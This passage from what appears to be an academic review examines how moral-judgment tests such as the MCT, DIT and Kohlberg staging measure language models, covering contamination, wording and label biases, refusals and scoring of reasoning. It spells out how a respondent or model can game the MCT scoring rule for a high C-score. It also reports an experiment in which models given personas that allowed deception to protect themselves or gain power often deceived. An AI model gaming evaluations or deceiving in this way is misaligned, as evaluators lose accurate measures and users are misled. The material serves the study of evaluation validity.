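Lind's 2021 defence of the test does not cite Biggs and Colesante, but his theory implies a reply to them. Lind follows Piaget in treating moral preferences and moral competence as two aspects of the same behaviour, which researchers can distinguish but cannot separate. If he is right, controlling for preference also removes part of the competence, and the remaining correlation does not describe any real group of people. This reply has some merit, though it also makes it harder to test whether the C-score measures something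 other than preference.

Studies without such controls give Lind more support. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind calls moral competence essential to democracy. The chapter on faking cites a study by Seitz (1991) of German secondary school pupils, whose C-scores correlated positively with understanding of democracy (.24), tolerance of ambiguity (.35) and opposition to authoritarianism (.33). *Moral Competence and Moral Judgment Measures in Association with Indices of Impartiality* (Faiciuc, 2023) reviews results from German undergraduates, among whom those with higher C-scores tended to value power (−.24) and conformity (−.21) less. These correlations are weak, and they do not contradict the American result, since people may be more democratic because they prefer higher stages rather than because they are consistent.

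Faiciuc's own three studies examined impartiality between people. Someone who acts on principle should help a stranger for the same reasons as a friend, so scores on a good test of moral judgment should correlate with impartial benevolence. Faiciuc compared the MCT with the short form of the Socio-Moral Reflection Questionnaire, another written test in Kohlberg's tradition, and found that the questionnaire seemed to reflect impartial benevolence better. The comparison is slightly biased towards the questionnaire, because Faiciuc calculated at least one of the measures of impartiality from its items, and Faiciuc also calls for larger and more varied samples. Even so, people who treat opposing arguments alike are apparently not always impartial between people.

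### Respondents who know the rule

Lind's design prevents one simple way of looking principled. A respondent might give +4 to the Stage 5 and 6 arguments for their own side, +1 to the other arguments for it, and −3 to everything against it. A rater who saw only the top choices would be impressed, but the respondent's C-score would be about 7. To score well, the respondent must also give credit to principled arguments for the opposite conclusion.

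But a respondent who likes lofty language wherever it appears can get a C-score of 100 by giving +4 to every Stage 5 and 6 argument on either side and 0 to everything else. Every argument in the MCT belongs to a stage, so the test has no equivalent of the DIT's meaningless items, which are there to catch people who choose by style. The MCT penalises partisanship, but a respondent can avoid partisanship without understanding any of the arguments.

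Anyone who knows the rule can therefore score 100 by ignoring the sides and giving arguments of the same stage the same rating. They need to recognize which arguments share a stage, but not which stages count as higher. A perfect score would look suspicious when averages rarely exceed 30, but a careful respondent can choose a more believable one. In the worked example above, reducing the preference for one's own side from ±2 to ±1 raises the C-score from 29 to 100 × 40/64, or about 63. That is higher than the average of the people whom Wasel chose as models of high competence.

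People who know the rule may still not find the task easy. Someone with strong feelings about euthanasia may dislike giving an opposing argument +4, even to score well. But writing down a number is much easier than being persuaded, and a language model can sort moral arguments by stage on request, as the judge model did in the study by Kasat and colleagues.

Lind forbids using the MCT where much depends on the result for a particular student, teacher or institution, and argues that tests used this way wear out within a few years and need new content. The MCT has kept the same two dilemmas for more than four decades, which makes old and new results easy to compare but also gives respondents plenty of opportunity to study the test. Certifying a model based on its C-score would be the kind of use Lind ruled out.

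### C-scores of language models

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024) gave the MCT 50 times each to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 in mid-2023. The average C-score was 19.3 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 29.0 for ChatGPT 4.0, a statistically significant difference. Both versions gave Stage 6 arguments their highest average ratings. Rashid and colleagues describe both C-scores as medium and comparable to those of doctors in training, but under the finer bands in *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students*, 19.3 would be low and 29.0 sufficient.

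The C-scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 for both versions. Random answers would vary about as much and would average slightly higher than ChatGPT 3.5 did. The models were not answering at random, since many of their ratings of individual arguments were fairly stable. ChatGPT 4.0, for example, rated the Stage 5 argument against the workers' action at 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.45. But nobody could have told this from the C-scores. They vary so much that one run is almost useless for judging a model, while an average of 50 runs has a standard error of only about 1.6 points.

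The ratings also show why the newer version didn't score higher. In the workers' dilemma, ChatGPT 4.0 gave arguments against the workers' action an average of 2.9 and arguments for it an average of 0.7. Side accounts for about 63% of the variation in its average ratings for this dilemma, and stage for about 31%. Like most people, it judged arguments largely by which side they supported, though it also preferred the principled ones. A test that measured only the preference for high-stage arguments would have missed the effect of side.

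Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima (2025) also compared people with chatbots on the MCT and found that people consistently scored higher. Kasat and colleagues compared stages instead and found that models scored far above the human reference figures. The two studies tested different models in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would be expected if models learned to favour mature-sounding arguments before they learned to apply them evenly.

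This difference may not last. Rashid and colleagues did not know whether ChatGPT's training data included the two dilemmas. Since then, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) has drawn on the MCT, the DIT and Kohlberg's interview for the starting scenarios of a dataset on moral reasoning, so the material now circulates among AI researchers too. The 2023 models may have scored modestly because the instructions did not prompt them to look for the scoring rule. If a current model scored 60, an evaluator would have to find out whether it weighs opposing arguments fairly or recognises the test and gives the answers that score well. The evaluator could start by explaining the rule to the model and measuring how much its score rises, then check whether it still credits opposing arguments in ordinary conversations that don't resemble the MCT.

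## Moral-judgment tests given to language models

Language models improved quickly on the DIT, which, unlike the MCT, does not penalise partisanship. In 2023, GPT-3 scored at chance and GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students. By August 2025, four popular chatbots all scored above the average of 54 that Rest and colleagues had found for graduate and professional students. Models look even more advanced when another model sorts their written answers into Kohlberg's stages, as in the study by Kasat and colleagues.

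### The first DIT studies

An early trial, *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), gave a short version of the DIT to the free version of ChatGPT and tentatively compared its reasoning to that of undergraduates. The paper assumes that ChatGPT had learned only from general text, without material specific to moral philosophy or psychology, but a model would come across the Heinz dilemma in general text from the internet.

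In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested seven models. They used five of the six DIT-1 dilemmas, omitting the doctor's dilemma because most models did not answer it, and wrote four new ones so that the models would not have seen them before. In one of these, a software engineer must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing a bug that endangers customers' privacy. Each prompt contained a story, its twelve items, and the usual requests for a verdict, ratings and rankings. Since the order of the options can affect a model's choices, they used 48 versions of each prompt, combining eight orders of the items with six orders of the possible verdicts.

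GPT-3's average P score was 29.8, just below the 30.6 expected from random rankings on these nine dilemmas. GPT-4 averaged 55.7, and the other five models fell in between. GPT-3 could not follow the full instructions, so Tanmay and colleagues asked it only for a verdict and its top four items. It often picked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content.

Yet Tanmay and colleagues also cite a score of about 30 for senior high school students, and the 20 they cite for junior high school students is below chance. The P score alone can't distinguish a model that chooses by position from a teenager who understands the items. The DIT's validity checks are supposed to help. Tanmay and colleagues describe the meaningless items as a reliability check, but report no results from them or any other check.

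If models scored well because they remembered the published test, they should do worse on new dilemmas. A follow-up study, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, lists ChatGPT's scores for each dilemma in English. They average about 40 on the five old dilemmas and 59 on the four new ones. This is evidence against memorised answers, but the new dilemmas may be easier, and neither paper reports human scores on them that would help check this. A model could also have learned to recognise postconventional items in any story.

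The follow-up used the same nine dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. ChatGPT averaged 48 in English but 26 in Hindi. The Hindi average counts one dilemma without a score as zero, and leaving that dilemma out raises it to about 29, still slightly below chance. GPT-4 varied less and stayed above 40 in every language.

These results bear on the old dispute over how verbal ability affects scores. People who differ in verbal ability have also led different lives, but here the same model scored lower in a language it was less proficient in. Errors by Google Translate, which translated both the prompts and the answers, may explain some of the drop. The paper mentions that irrelevant items can reveal inattention but ignores them in its analysis. It also warns that the results are not enough to justify using models to make moral judgments.

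### The DIT-2 and newer chatbots

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the whole DIT-2 to each of four chatbots ten times in the last week of August 2025.

| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | Postconventional (P) | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
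| ChatGPT-5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

Every run fell into the category for people with a clear and settled preference for postconventional reasoning. Han and Chua report no validity checks, but their averages allow a guess at the result of one. Each chatbot's three schema scores, which are shares of the ranking points, add up to exactly 100. Unless Han and Chua rescaled the scores, no run gave points to meaningless items, so the chatbots were not just choosing whatever sounded loftiest. However, a model that knows the test would also avoid these items.

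Each chatbot's P scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9. Han and Chua treat this as consistency, but they repeated the same prompts each time, so the results don't show whether reordering the items would change the scores. They write that ChatGPT-5 relied on personal interest more than both versions of Claude, although its personal-interest score was the lowest. They suggest that adjustments during training may explain why Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, but they did not test this.

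Some research on later models has moved away from stages. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scores answers with rubrics, some of which the same models wrote.

### Thirteen models and six stages

Kasat and colleagues gave their models six dilemmas with no ready-made considerations. The dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor's duty to tell the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts: a plain request for a response, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. This produced 702 answers if none failed.

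The mean stage was 5.20 with the plain prompt, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 in the philosopher role. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out," but with only 13 models, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The scale ends at 6, so the philosopher role raised the mean by about half of the largest possible increase over the plain prompt. Yussen's participants also scored higher on the DIT when they imagined themselves as philosophers.

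None of the three prompts asked for less mature reasoning. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, wrote prompts to elicit particular stages of Kohlberg's theory and used the DIT to verify that the answers matched. A model may therefore reason at a high stage by default, but its stage may change with its instructions. An evaluator would need to test a model with the background instructions it will have in use.

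Model size made little difference. The models' averages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17.

Language models also did the scoring, and they may have favored a style they were themselves trained to produce. Kasat and colleagues reply that three judge models gave similar average stages of 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. But judges can give the same average and still disagree about individual answers, and models trained in similar ways may share a bias.

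*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026) provides better evidence. Two people trained in Kohlberg's scoring rated models' answers to 20 other dilemmas. The raters agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85), and their average scores for the models were between 4.5 and 5.1 before any extra training. They gave GPT-4o 4.9 in English, compared with 5.22 in the study by Kasat and colleagues. The different dilemmas could explain this gap, so the high scores do not seem to be mainly the result of using models as judges.

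### The human baseline and the consistency figures

The share of answers at Stages 5 and 6 is uncertain because Kasat and colleagues report figures that disagree. Their overall figures put 10% of answers at Stage 4 and another 4% below it. But in their breakdown by model, only two of the 13 models gave Stage 4 answers, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of the total. The share at Stages 5 and 6 could therefore be 86% or about 98%. Either figure supports the claim that the models sound postconventional.

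The comparison with people is weaker. Kasat and colleagues say they took their human reference figures from the Moral Machine experiment by Awad and colleagues, supplemented in places by the wider literature on moral development. That experiment asked people which lives a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It recorded their choices but did not assign anyone a stage, so it can't show that half of adults' answers belong to Stage 4.

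To measure how far each model was from this baseline, Kasat and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is the share of a model's answers at a given stage, q is the human share, and m is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One of the paper's figures shows a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, while another shows every model above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The two ranges can't both be right for the same measure. Applying the formula to the overall percentages gives about 0.36, although the average of the models' separate divergences can be higher.

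Their consistency result has a different problem. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above .90 and conclude that the models give "logically indistinguishable" responses to different dilemmas. According to their appendix, they treated models as the subjects and dilemmas as the raters. The formula for this version is

ICC = (MS_models − MS_error) / (MS_models + 5 × MS_error)

MS_models reflects how much the models' averages differ, MS_error reflects the variation left after allowing for differences between models and between dilemmas, and 5 is the number of dilemmas minus one. Suppose three models score 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 on one dilemma and 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 on another. The coefficient would be 1, even though every model scored a full stage lower on the second dilemma. A high value means the models keep their positions relative to each other, not that they give the same answer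 every time. This method also produces one coefficient for the whole group, so it can't support the claim that every model exceeded .90. Another figure in the paper uses a different version of the coefficient and describes DeepSeek V3.1 as having notably low consistency.

The models' average stages varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. But this may be a ceiling effect, since almost every answer was already in the top two categories. The DIT can show more variation because it scores rankings of twelve items. In the six-language study, ChatGPT's English P scores ranged from 21 on the escaped prisoner to 71 on the engineer's wedding. In Kasat and colleagues' data, the models' choices also varied with the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, but nearly all followed it in the doctor's.

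### Mismatches between reasons and choices

Kasat and colleagues regard what they call moral decoupling as their most direct evidence. It occurs when a model gives Stage 5 or 6 reasons for a choice more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

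In one of their analyses, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking a rule as the "principled" action, so a model that gives principled reasons for following a rule counts as inconsistent. Kohlberg's scheme doesn't require principled reasoning to lead to rule-breaking. A doctor can tell a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to decide, which is a postconventional reason for following an ordinary rule. Kasat and colleagues therefore seem to have measured something other than incoherence, which a model would show if it argued for a right to life above all property and then told Heinz to respect the druggist's property.

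To find real mismatches, someone would have to read each answer and check whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. Kasat and colleagues propose a useful test for future work that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the correct action. Even that test would only show which action the model chooses in text, not how it acts.

### Mature language without the substance

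The claim of moral ventriloquism is that training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without its substance. Kasat and colleagues admit that their data are correlational and that their argument could be circular. Reasoning at Kohlberg's highest stages resembles what developers reward in training, so a high score may only mean that the test and the training favor the same kind of answer.

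One of their replies is that Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say received less moral training, used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower mean stage. However, its mean of 5.33 was higher than those of six other models, including Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size that averaged 5.00. They also reply that reasoning-trained models had the highest stages but a distinct vocabulary, which suggests two separate mechanisms. Yet one of these models, DeepSeek R1, averaged only 5.33, the same as Qwen3-30B Coder. Elsewhere they also report that the reasoning-trained models' vocabulary largely overlaps with that of other models once they allow for answer length.

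In response to the worry about biased judges, the paper argues that uniformly generous scoring could not produce the high intraclass correlation. That is true if a judge adds the same amount to every score, but a judge that gives a 5 or 6 to anything written in a mature style would hide differences between dilemmas. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether style matters. One analysis finds that dense meaning and complex syntax are the best predictors of a high stage, while another finds no significant link with syntax.

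Endo tested the two parts of the claim more directly by training models to reason at Stage 6. The models learned from 50 dilemmas to prefer a Stage 6 answer to their own earlier one. On 20 new dilemmas, the human raters then gave every model an average score between 5.6 and 6.0. Even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, rose from 4.5 to 5.8, so a small set of examples is evidently enough to teach a high stage score.

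Endo also gave the models 40 prompts that assigned them a persona allowed to deceive people to protect itself or gain power. After the training, GPT-4o's rate of deceptive responses fell from 45% to 22.5% in English and from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese. Two Llama 3 models still gave deceptive responses 87.5% and 75% of the time, despite stage scores of 5.6 and 5.8. The rates for two Qwen3 models rose, but chance could explain the increases.

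The Llama results show that a model can learn Stage 6 language and still go along with deception. But the experiment trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the difference in method may explain the different outcomes. The persona also allowed deception, so the test partly measured obedience to instructions. The experiment makes it more plausible that ventriloquism can occur, but it does not show that ordinary training caused it in the 13 models that Kasat and colleagues tested.

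Another way to test for substance is to make respondents find the morally important facts themselves. Classic dilemmas contain few irrelevant details, and the DIT even supplies the considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat were significantly worse than people without philosophical training at picking out what mattered, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o1 did about as well as people. No model was significantly worse at reaching a clear conclusion, so a test that scored only conclusions would have missed the weakness. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found a similar gap, since most evaluations check whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios.

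### What human norms mean for a model

Tanmay and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasoning as equivalent to that of graduate students. In human norms, P scores are linked to age and schooling, so a person who scores 55 has probably spent years in education and practised making decisions with other people. GPT-4 got the same score without doing either, and the study does not show which of the traits that usually accompany a high score in people it has.

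The label also depends on which norms a researcher picks. Tanmay and colleagues cite averages of 40 to 46 for college students, while the college seniors in the DIT-2 study averaged 34 on the original test. ChatGPT's score of 48 is slightly above the 40 to 46 range and far above 34. Four of the nine dilemmas behind GPT-4's score have no human norms.

The type of test affects scores even more. On the DIT-2, the chatbots' P scores were 4 to 10 points above the graduate average. When Kasat and colleagues had models write their own arguments, the share of postconventional answers was more than four times the human reference figure. Rest's group thought people scored at low stages in interviews partly because producing an argument takes effort. Models write fluent arguments easily, which may explain part of their lead in written answers.

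Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the gap between models' scores and human norms. Han and Chua treat high scores as a sign of advanced moral development, and Claude 4.1's lower score as a shortcoming for developers to correct. Kasat and colleagues expect genuine moral reasoning in models to resemble human development and settle around Stage 4, where they think most adults are, so they treat high scores as a warning sign. Both interpretations assume that human development is the right standard for a model. But Claude 4.1's lower score does not mean that Claude 4 regressed as it aged, and a model, which has no childhood, might reason well without passing through the lower stages.

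Evaluators could instead test what a score predicts in models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) evaluates human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and uses GPT-4o to check which course of action other models recommend when advising on dilemmas. A similar study of P scores or stages would test whether higher-scoring models give better moral advice, as judged by people who do not know the scores.

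## Experiments on the consistency of models' moral answers

A person who takes the DIT twice may remember the first attempt, and people differ from one another in ways the experimenter can't control. Kunka had to compare separate groups of 15 students to test the effect of an audience. A language model has no memory of earlier conversations unless the evaluator supplies one. An evaluator can therefore give it the same dilemma thousands of times, change one detail, and attribute any difference beyond chance to that detail. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million such trials on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

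The DIT checks for signs of carelessness within one completed test. With models, researchers can instead ask many versions of the same question and count how often the judgment changes when nothing morally important has changed.

### Counting flips

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas in pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that favours killing the deer should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

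The table shows invented results for 20 such pairs.

| Friend waits for instructions | Friend will go ahead | Outcome the model favours | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The act, both times | 9 |
| No | Yes | No act, both times | 5 |
| No | No | Changes | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Changes | 1 |

The model's judgment flips in 6 of 20 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. But models often vary when they answer the same question twice. If this model gives its usual judgment on each dilemma in 80% of runs, two runs of an identical question will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so the rewording may have had no effect. To find out, an evaluator has to run each version many times and compare how often the model gives each judgment.

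Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs. Their results imply flip rates from 16% for Llama 3.1 70B to 56% for Gemma 3 12B. Most flips came from answering no both times, which they call omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, at 6%, but it answered yes both times in 23% of pairs, so it flipped more often than two of the other models. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose these dilemmas for being contentious. In random samples from their full set, omission bias averaged about 17%, compared with 30% for the contentious dilemmas.

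Some of these flips may not be mistakes. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one, and someone with that view could refuse both to order the killing of the deer and to interfere with a friend who is about to kill it. An evaluator has to show that the two versions are morally equivalent before treating a flip as an error.

### Order, labels and yes/no questions

Nobody's duties depend on whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)", so changing the labels should not change a model's moral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a small model, Llama 2 7B, chose whom a self-driving car should spare in 50,000 dilemmas. When "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or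 gave no valid answer, whatever the options were.

Newer and larger models are also sensitive to the form of a question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer no, even when the question was reworded so that the consistent answer was yes. Both biases reappeared with reworded dilemmas and with real stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the forum stories differed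 by an average of only 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings.

The fourth study looked for the cause of the biases by comparing two versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed the biases, while the version trained only to predict text did not. Kasat and colleagues suspect that chatbot training also produces high-stage language. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it shows that chatbot training can change how a model answers moral questions without making its judgments more coherent.

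*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for a tendency to agree and instead found a tendency to say no. In English, replacing the options "A" and "B" with "yes" and "no" increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

A model that answers "no" too often may be drawn to the word itself, to the place where it is printed, or to the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these influences. Let p₊ be how often a model endorses an act when that requires saying yes (to "Do you approve?"), and p₋ how often it endorses the act when that requires saying no (to "Do you oppose?"). The difference, b = p₊ − p₋, is zero for a consistent respondent. Measuring it once with "yes" printed first (b₁) and once with "no" printed first (b₂) gives

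word effect = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position effect = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning, b₁ was −0.91, close to the lowest possible value of −1. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so b₂ must have been about −0.49. The model tended to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last. With neutral labels in place of yes and no, it did not clearly favor either verdict.

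GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its b₁ was −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. A pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled this out in the yes/no version. Reversing the question and the order of the options therefore can't rule out this kind of bias.

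These effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. A model can therefore have a low flip rate just because the evaluator chose few such dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of 18 dilemmas, and its small overall bias concealed two large effects in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17, and its answers still hardly changed, which is much better evidence of stability.

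Reasoning before answering helped some models. For example, it brought Sonnet 4.5's b₁ 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's b₁ stayed about the same, even though its tendency to affirm the question fell by half. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias, while asking it to answer first and then argue against its answer increased the bias. Models may tend to defend an answer once they have given it, so an evaluator should record whether the reasons came before or after the answer.

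Other experiments change who is in the dilemma. In 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan varied the protected attributes of the people involved, and all nine models showed significant biases.

### Refusals as missing data

The DIT limits missing answers on the assumption that people skip questions because they lack motivation. Models leave questions unanswered for other reasons, and the missing answers can hide a clear judgment. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" In this problem, pulling the lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o said yes in 14% of runs and no in about 17%. In the rest, it refused or gave no clear answer.

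GPT-4o favoured pulling the lever in about 45% of its clear answers. But when Himmelreich asked whether pulling it was "morally permissible", the model answered yes in 99% of runs. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it.

Himmelreich thinks "Should I" triggered a safety response because it asks for advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that described the scenario apparently still asked for advice. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. Still, the missing answers were clearly not a random sample of the model's judgments.

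Missing answers can also raise a DIT score. In the study by Tanmay and colleagues, PaLM-2 did not answer the escaped prisoner dilemma, on which all the other models did poorly. Leaving out that dilemma raises GPT-4's average P score from 55.7 to 58.8. The DIT allows a respondent to skip one whole dilemma, so a model gains an advantage if it refuses one it would do badly on.

When a model refused to answer, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) sent a standard follow-up request to choose one of the options. This completes the data but mixes freely given answers with forced ones. Huang let models answer in their own words and had two other models classify each decision, with "no clear commitment" as a separate category. Both classified 97.5% of the 23,035 answers as a clear decision, and they never disagreed about which course the model had chosen. An evaluator who uses this method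 can report refusals separately.

Even a complete set of answers can go out of date. In Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, although the model version had not changed. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat the tests regularly and test the whole system people will use.

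### Ratings and rankings

Comparing ratings with rankings exposes people who answer at random. A model can pass this check more easily, because it can see its own ratings when it writes the rankings and only needs to copy their order. A stricter version would collect the ratings and rankings in separate conversations, so that the model couldn't refer back to its earlier answers.

Huang's experiment suggests that current models could pass the stricter check too. The models rated each dilemma under 24 combinations of scale and wording, each in a new conversation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical spread between equivalent versions was about 0.14, far less than the largest yes/no effects. The median correlation across models between these ratings and the decisions they stated in their own words was .87. This supports the DIT's use of ratings, although the models rated whole courses of action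 rather than the single considerations that DIT respondents rate.

Models that answer similar questions consistently may still be inconsistent across different kinds of questions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, describes a study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 by Nunes and colleagues. Within each of two moral questionnaires, the models were about as consistent as people. But the abstract values they endorsed on one questionnaire explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases on the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Comparing a model's ratings with its rankings would not reveal this problem, because both concern the same twelve items.

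The limit on identical ratings would probably flag few models, since every model in Huang's study used the whole range of the scale across the dilemmas. Models are more likely to answer according to an item's position, as GPT-3 did on the DIT, and a model that does this can still give varied ratings. Reordering the items, as Tanmay and colleagues did, exposes this pattern and is a better safeguard for models than any limit on identical ratings.

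### Meaningless items and relevant facts

The meaningless items might catch a weak model that chooses by style, but capable models can recognise nonsense. The chatbots that Han and Chua tested apparently gave these items no points. A harder task is to pick out the facts that matter morally from others that make sense but have no moral importance.

Kilov and Hendy and their colleagues tested this in two steps. They first gave six models 12 short scenarios from published datasets, and 590 people compared the answers in pairs without needing to agree with their verdicts. The analysis used a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that judges prefer a model's answer to a human one is

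P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

A β of 0 means judges have no preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of 0.14 for identifying the relevant facts, so judges would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. None of the models did significantly worse than people on any of the five skills the judges assessed. The human answers were better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six for each scenario.

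On the researchers' new scenarios, with the important facts hidden among irrelevant ones, Claude's β fell to −0.35, or about 41%. These scenarios were both less familiar and more cluttered than the published ones, so it is unclear whether the model had previously relied on memory or on other people's selection of the facts. An evaluator could find out by adding irrelevant facts to published scenarios and removing them from new ones. Either would be a problem for certification, because a model in use will encounter unfamiliar situations in which nobody has picked out the important facts.

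### Published dilemmas in training data

At least one famous dilemma, the trolley problem, is certainly in the training data. Himmelreich's original prompt left out what the lever does and who is on the tracks, yet OpenAI's o3-mini recommended pulling it in every run. The context for that answer could only have come from the model's training.

The evidence that models have seen the DIT's items and scoring key is less direct, since none of these studies examined a model's training data. Tanmay and colleagues had to buy the DIT-1 dilemmas from the University of Alabama, so the items may circulate less freely than the Heinz story. However, their paper explains the P score with a worked example, and its appendix prints the four dilemmas they wrote to avoid this problem. For the dataset in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, a language model wrote nine variations on each of 16 dilemmas from human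 moral-judgment tests, and the resulting 144 dilemmas are available in six languages. A developer who trains a new model on public text could easily include them.

New dilemmas are therefore a better safeguard if the evaluator keeps them private and replaces them often. Rest's group found it easy to write new stories for human test-takers, and a language model can now produce hundreds in an afternoon. But even private stories are a weak defence against test-wiseness if their items are the same kinds as the DIT's.

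### Scoring the reasoning

An evaluator can examine the reasoning behind a model's answers instead of comparing the answers themselves. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them, and keeps half of the scenarios private to limit contamination. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, which include mentioning a particular person's interests and explaining a trade-off. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks which criteria a response meets.

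For example, a response that meets a criterion weighted +3, misses one weighted +2 and avoids a mistake weighted −3 would earn 6 of 8 points, or 75%. The verdict should not affect the score. To check this, the designers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets received nearly the same average score.

The designers scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its results for individual models). The stage scores from Kasat and colleagues do not show this weakness. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* revisits such pessimistic results with newer models, so the 2025 figures may already understate what models can do.

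Test-wiseness can also raise process scores, because a response that lists more considerations has more chances to meet a criterion. The smaller models in several families scored higher than the larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more steps. After the designers corrected for length, the largest models usually came first. The correction divides the score by the average length of the responses, so it can reward a model for leaving out something useful.

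Scores for the reasoning also correlated only .21 with scores for the final answers, or .47 after the length correction. Neither correlation was statistically significant with so few models. Good preliminary reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a well-reasoned answer. An evaluator should score both the reasoning and the answer, since users may see only the answer.

### Models told to answer as someone else

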